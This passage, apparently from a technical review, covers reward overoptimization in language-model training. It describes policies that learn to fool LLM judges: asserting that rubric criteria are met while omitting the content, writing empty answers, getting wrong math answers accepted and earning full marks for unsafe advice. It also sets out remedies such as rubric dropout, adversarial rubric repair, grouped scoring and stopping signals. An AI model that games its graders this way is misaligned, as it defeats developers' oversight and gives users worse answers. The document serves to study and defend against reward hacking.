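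A plausible explanation for the late climb is that a judge shares some errors with the reference and makes others of its own. When a policy exploits the judge's own errors, its proxy reward rises and its reference reward falls, as in ordinary overoptimization. Imitating the reference's reasoning may remove many of those errors but leave the shared ones. The policy would then take longer to find an error it can exploit, and exploiting a shared error would raise both scores. Liu and colleagues didn't test this account, but it fits the long slow phase and the failure of the judges that learned to reason from scores alone. GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that several language models share some errors, although OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

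### A contrary result in creative writing

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that judges that didn't reason usually trained better policies than judges that did. They used a 32-billion-parameter reference model trained to predict which of two short stories had received more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They trained smaller judges on the reference model's choices, then used those judges to train policies by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the judge picks the better story in each pair.

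The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on stored stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to the reference preferring that policy about 67 percent of the time. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by non-reasoning judges. In a separate test, a reasoning judge that agreed with the reference on 79.2 percent of pairs trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that agreed on 82.3 percent.

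The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues used a reference that gave verdicts without reasoning, so their judges learned to reason from the verdicts alone. Judges trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' study. Neither study supports the idea that any judge becomes a safer reward once it reasons.

Raychev and colleagues can't rule out that their reference favored the non-reasoning judges, which shared its model family and answer format. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best checkpoint trained by a non-reasoning judge began with the same line, and the reference still rated them highly. A larger Qwen model that compared a sample of the best outputs showed no clear preference, choosing those from models trained by non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases.

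### References that can detect a misled judge

A reference reward can expose this kind of failure only if it isn't misled by the same things as the training judge. In mathematics, the correct answer can serve as that reference. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered grade-school math problems with its reasoning mode off, judged its own answers and was trained on those judgments. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that was correct stayed near 20 percent.

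Zhou then gave the wrong answers to other judges. The figures are the share that each judge accepted in one of three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all required to accept | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1% | 1% |

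The policy trained only against Qwen3-4B, but after training, a larger judge, judges from other companies and a panel that had to be unanimous all accepted more wrong answers. The panel accepted an average of 65 percent of wrong answers over the three runs. Using any of these judges as the reference would have overrated the trained policy.

The last row uses the same small model that failed in the first. When told to recompute the answer while checking the policy's solution, it still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers on a smaller test set. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, the acceptance rate for wrong answers was again about 1 percent, even though it could see the policy's answer. This may help explain why GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning offered so little protection, since it reasoned about a response it had already read and had no answer of its own to compare it with.

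Having the judge answer independently helps only if it can solve the task. On programming problems, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters overrated the selected programs slightly more when it had to commit to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, so it does not directly apply to essays or medical advice. Zhou leaves that extension to future work.

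How much a judge can overrate a policy also depends on how often the policy fails, so a reference judge is least trustworthy on tasks the policy mostly can't do. If a share $a$ of the policy's answers is correct, the acceptance rate can't exceed the accuracy by more than $1 - a$. For the policy with 20 percent accuracy, the limit is about 80 points, and the observed gap was 74. When the same model could reason step by step, its accuracy was 84 percent before training, and the gap was only 9 points.

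Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how much a larger judge helps, using problems with known answers. Wang trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against judges that only had to say whether a solution was correct. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 68 to 100 percent while accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent, which is evidence against the smaller judge. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 47 to 58 percent and accuracy stayed at 33 percent. That flat accuracy isn't evidence against the larger judge, because rewarding correct answers directly didn't clearly improve this small policy either. Size is not a reliable guide across model families, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three developers differed widely in how many wrong answers they came to accept.

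Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the reference has to be made independent in some other way. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose responses increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric while leaving out the derivation or explanation the user had requested. Its fix for grading was to have the judge ignore such claims and quote a supporting passage for every content criterion it marked as met. Using this method on stored responses gives a second score for the same text. In the chicken example, the judge would have to quote "keep an eye on it" as the warning against the counter, and anyone checking the quotation would see that it gives no such warning. This works better for missing content than for false content, because quotations can't show that a passage is true.

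Criteria that the policy never trained on can also reveal a decline, as the physicians' criteria did in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. They are less reliable if a language model applies them and the policy has learned to mislead language models in general, because the judge can still be misled in the same ways under new criteria.

Human review is the most direct check on open-ended work. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading outputs from a policy that GPT-OSS-120B rated highly, and the sudden climb after 700 steps would have been a good place to start.

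## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A stronger judge removed most of the late decline in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, but it costs more and can't add criteria missing from the rubric. Yazdani and colleagues reduced judging costs by having the judge check only the half of the criteria that best separated the current responses. The resulting policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained with full judging. Both scores measured how many rubric criteria the responses met, so the comparison can't show whether checking fewer criteria affects overoptimization.

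The other remedies keep the judge and change which criteria count, what they cover, how the verdicts add up, or when training stops.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, makes the rubric a less stable target by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging and the developer can still log the full score.

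All responses to a prompt have to be graded on the same random selection of rubric criteria. Suppose a careful judge graded two responses about the chicken, but skipped the criterion on the time estimate for response A and the one on warning against the counter for response B. Both would get full marks, although B's advice is unsafe.

The effect on training depends on how a response earns its lead over the rest of its group. Let $f$ be the probability of dropping a criterion and $\delta_i$ the response's verdict on criterion $i$ minus the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's weighted lead has

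$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2\,\delta_i^2$$

For example, one response might lead by 6 points on a single criterion and another by 1 point on each of six criteria. If $f$ is 0.5, both lead by an average of 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 points for the first response and 1.2 for the second. Dropout therefore makes a lead on one criterion much less reliable than an equal lead spread across six. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

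The formula also suggests that dropout adds noise to the incentive to earn false credit but doesn't remove it. The average lead keeps its sign, so a response that earns false credit still tends to score higher.

Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. In a training rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, one criterion requires the response to note that the injury becomes much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another requires a section with its own heading that states the same thing. If dropout removes each criterion independently half the time, it removes both on only 25 percent of steps, so the policy can still earn credit for the statement on 75 percent. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so it removes both half the time. The grouping is imperfect, and in the same rubric it put two criteria about the peak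 age of 2 to 3 in different groups.

The next table gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600. The last column shows how much Block Dropout added to ordinary dropout at a rate of about 50 percent.

| Test | Policy | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped | Added by Block Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| ResearchQA | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
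| ResearchQA | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench-Hard | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |

Dropout helped on ResearchQA at every model size and at both rates. The 8-billion-parameter policy gained the most, 7.0 points, but still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. The gains were largest on criteria that require substance. At step 600, for instance, this policy met 55.9 percent of the criteria that require a comparison, up from 41.9 percent without dropout.

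The medical gains could be due to chance. The largest, 3.0 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, disappeared when the researchers repeated the run. Block Dropout's 2.8-point gain over ordinary dropout in the same row comes from the second of two runs with each method. In the first runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

To see whether dropout only postponed the decline, the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes over the data. The policies trained with dropout stayed ahead after the peak in both subjects. Dropout therefore seems to reduce the decline, not just delay it, but doesn't eliminate it.

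Dropping too many criteria can lower scores. At a 60 percent dropout rate, the medical average was 27.7, below the 28.2 without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good. Another method, which gave extra weight to the criteria on which responses differed most, scored even lower, at 27.0. The researchers suspect that it concentrated optimization pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

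### Filling gaps in the rubric

Negative criteria can subtract credit for faults that the existing criteria don't mention, which dropout can't do. RIFL, the rubric method that scored slightly below the Skywork preference model in the GRPO runs by Jiang and colleagues, adds a fixed set of negative criteria aimed at known failures. Mahmoud and colleagues note that He and colleagues, who developed RIFL, had seen policies write long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. A fixed list is easy to reuse, but it covers only faults that someone has already noticed.

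Other methods add criteria during training. According to *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Rezaei and colleagues find new criteria by comparing the policy's responses with reference responses, and Ding and colleagues train a rubric writer alongside the policy. DR Tulu, a system for writing research reports, also uses evolving rubrics. If a policy started recommending hot water for the chicken at step 150, comparing its response with a sound answer could reveal the change and lead to a new criterion against it.

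Until then, the policy would continue to receive the full score for the dangerous advice. The comparisons also need a capable model throughout training. Because the rubric keeps changing, the training reward no longer measures progress against a fixed standard, so the reference needs fixed criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues leave both negative criteria and online updates to future work, so their runs can't show how much of the decline either would prevent.

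RubricArmor looks for gaps before training. In each round,

1. an attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task,
2. the judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another model, which can't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious, and
3. a repair model revises the rubric, and the change stands only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewing model approves.

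The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that placed Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics ranked the better response higher 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for rubrics refined with the method of Zhang and colleagues and 70.1 percent for first drafts. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing a complete bad answer. The repaired rubrics were hardly any longer than the first drafts, so the gain didn't come from piling on criteria.

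Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did better. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HealthBench-Hard rose from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 30.0 for the method of Zhang and colleagues. But training lasted only about 47 updates (three passes over 2,000 prompts in batches of 128), and the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini didn't peak on HealthBench until step 200. The RubricArmor runs therefore show better early progress, but not whether the repaired rubrics prevent a later decline.

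One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the rubrics and the attacks, confirmed the faults, and made and reviewed the repairs, so a fault it doesn't detect could get past every stage.

### Grouping criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric to keep easy points from offsetting a serious failure. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of the task, and a response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit.

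The chicken rubric shows why the grouping itself matters. In both groupings below, the group that contains the warning also includes a failure clause about unsafe thawing methods.

| Scoring | Response A | Response B | Complete answer that also recommends hot water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10/11 (0.91) | 8/11 (0.73) | 11/11 (1.00) |
| Warning, water changes and prompt cooking in one group, the rest in another | 7/11 (0.64) | 4/11 (0.36) | 4/11 (0.36) |
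| Warning and prompt cooking in one group, the rest in another | 5/11 (0.45) | 6/11 (0.55) | 6/11 (0.55) |

A clearly outscores both unsafe answers under the first grouping, but under the second it loses six points for leaving out the time estimate and scores below both.

In medicine, ProRubric raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's appropriateness score to 36.8, recovering 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum. Asking the judge for one overall score recovered almost exactly as much without any grouping. The failure clauses accounted for 2.3 of ProRubric's points. They also corrected one of the incentives measured before training, so that recommending an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the reward by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3.

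In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 of about 11 points, while simpler changes to the scoring recovered at most 3.2. Rewriting the criteria as part of the grouping seems to matter more there.

Appropriateness also declined more slowly with ProRubric. In the runs with saved checkpoints, it was 50.3 at step 50 and 35.3 at the end, compared with 35.9 and 23.8 for the weighted sum. It kept falling because ProRubric still adds the groups together, so a policy can earn more reward by writing more. Answers after training with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the length of the untrained model's.

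Imitation did better than any of these rewards in medicine. Training the model to copy the example answers released with the rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3. Its HealthBench score of 35.1 was about the same as ProRubric's 34.7. But it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where ProRubric lost only 0.1. Developers who have good example answers should include imitation as a baseline before they try reinforcement learning.

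### Predicting the first loophole

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one a policy will exploit first. They measure two things before training: the share $p$ of the starting policy's responses that show a suspect pattern, and the judge's false-positive rate, the share of those responses that it wrongly accepts. With $N$ responses per training step,

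$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Exposure is the number of responses per step that would earn reward through the pattern. In their runs $N$ was 256. If a pattern appears in 4 percent of responses and fools the judge 20 percent of the time, its exposure is 2.0. A pattern that fools the judge 90 percent of the time but appears in only 0.3 percent of responses has an exposure of 0.7, so the policy is likely to exploit it later, if at all.

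The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. They tested 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The untrained policy almost never wrote these answers, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure appeared first. Ranking patterns by false-positive rate alone identified the first one in 6 runs, and ranking them by how often the policy produced them did so in 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer is often the only response in its group to earn any reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

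In two further runs, the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. If several shortcuts have similar exposure, adding a negative criterion that penalizes one of them may delay exploitation very little.

A developer could make the same measurements for a rubric by counting how often the starting policy opens with a generic summary or adds a stock disclaimer, and how often the judge gives false credit for it. The threshold of 1.92 wouldn't apply, because a false credit on one of 30 criteria changes the reward much less than accepting an empty answer does. The method also requires a list of suspected exploits and predicts only the first one to emerge. In several runs, a pattern with lower initial exposure later became dominant because the judge accepted it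 more often.

### Knowing when to stop

The training reward rarely shows when a policy has peaked, and a panel of frontier judges is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. They then compare how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

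$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(y_j) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(y_j)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token and $n$ is the number of responses. If the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric, the gap moves toward zero. If it starts writing something else to get a higher score from the judge, the gap widens again.

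This works only if the responses written with the rubric stay good throughout training, and they did. In the medical run with the weaker judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83. Even the starting model scored 0.75 when given the rubric, far above the trained policy's best score without it.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. The timing of the peak is more useful than the correlation, because two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge in medicine, the two peaks coincided for the 7B and 14B policies, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the score for the 32B policy.

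In these medical runs, the checkpoint chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 percent below the best panel score, while the one chosen by the training reward scored between 0.45 and 1.81 percent below it. The difference is small because the panel's score had declined only slightly. A good stopping signal would help much more in a run where the score falls as steeply as in those on ResearchQA.

The gap measures whether the policy follows the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric leaves out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept moving toward zero until the end of the medical run, yet the panel preferred the starting model when judging without the rubric. The gap also has no direct equivalent for a preference model, which has no written criteria to put in the instructions.

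### Remedies for preference models

Developers of preference models have similar remedies. One is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models so that an error peculiar to one has less influence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Errors that all the models share will remain, just as the unanimous panel in Zhou's mathematics experiment accepted more wrong answers after training.

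The Rubric Dropout paper by Yang and colleagues notes that ensembles require training and running extra models, and describes dropout as an implicit ensemble that needs no extra judging. The comparison only partly holds, because the same judge scores every random selection of criteria. If that judge favors long answers on most criteria, dropping half the criteria leaves the bias in place.

A developer can keep a preference model up to date with the policy by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds, but so did the gains. Retraining on new comparisons is the counterpart of adding criteria to a rubric during training, and both have a recurring cost.

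A KL penalty can be used with either reward, but it acted much like early stopping in the 2022 experiments and failed to prevent the decline with Liu and colleagues' largest non-reasoning judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that, with rubric rewards, a KL coefficient of 0.04 brought appropriateness back near the untrained model's level. Rubric coverage and answer length also returned to near their untrained levels, so the penalty had mostly stopped the policy from learning.

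### The cost of inspection and repair

When the fault is in the criteria, a rubric is easier to inspect and repair than a preference model. A developer can add a missing criterion to the rubric and use it at the next training step. To fix the same fault in a preference model, the developer must collect enough comparisons to reveal it and more to correct it, then retrain the model and test it for new shortcuts.

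This advantage shrinks with scale. The science training set that Yang and colleagues used for Rubric Dropout has 29,418 prompts with an average of 27 criteria each, or about 800,000 criteria. Nobody will read them all, so in practice another language model has to search for faults, and it will miss some. Missing criteria are also harder to find than bad ones because there is nothing to read.

Reading the rubric won't reveal a fault in the judge, which is a neural network just as a preference model is. But the judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so a developer can compare its verdicts with a stronger judge's to find which criteria it got wrong, and compare the two judges' explanations to see why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false credits by cause this way. When two preference models disagree about a response, the developer has only two numbers to compare.

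A preference model can be cheaper to run. It scores a response in one pass, while a rubric judge may have to write 30 verdicts for each of 16 responses to every prompt. A team that trains many policies could spend more on judging than it saves on repairs.

### A procedure for choosing a reward

1. Audit the judge. Have experts or a stronger panel grade several hundred of the starting policy's responses, separately for each subject. Price and size are poor guides. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B agreed with their panel on 90.4 percent of medical verdicts, nearly as often as GPT-OSS-120B (92.1 percent). GPT-5-nano gave false credit in 7.7 percent of medical verdicts but 13.0 percent of science verdicts. Repeat the audit during training, because a policy can learn to trigger errors that were rare at the start.

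2. Audit the criteria. Take some ordinary answers and delete the most important advice, insert a false claim, or name a required item without explaining it. Each of these edits should lower the reward, or at least not raise it, by comparison with a harmless paraphrase. Then have a model attack the rubrics, preferably a different one from the model that wrote them. Repair what it finds before training.

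3. Run both rewards. Use the same prompts and starting policy, and train the preference model on labels from the source that supplied the rubrics. If the budget allows, add a run in which the judge gives one overall score without criteria.

4. Watch an outside reference every 20 to 25 steps. It should include criteria that neither reward used, comparisons of whole answers with the untrained model's, and a sample of outputs for someone to read. A sudden jump in any score is a good reason to read more of them.

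5. Stop at the reference's peak. A peak is visible only afterwards, so save every checkpoint and decide in advance how many evaluations without improvement will end the run. Choose the best checkpoint on one set of prompts and confirm it on another. If it doesn't beat the untrained model there, keep the untrained model.
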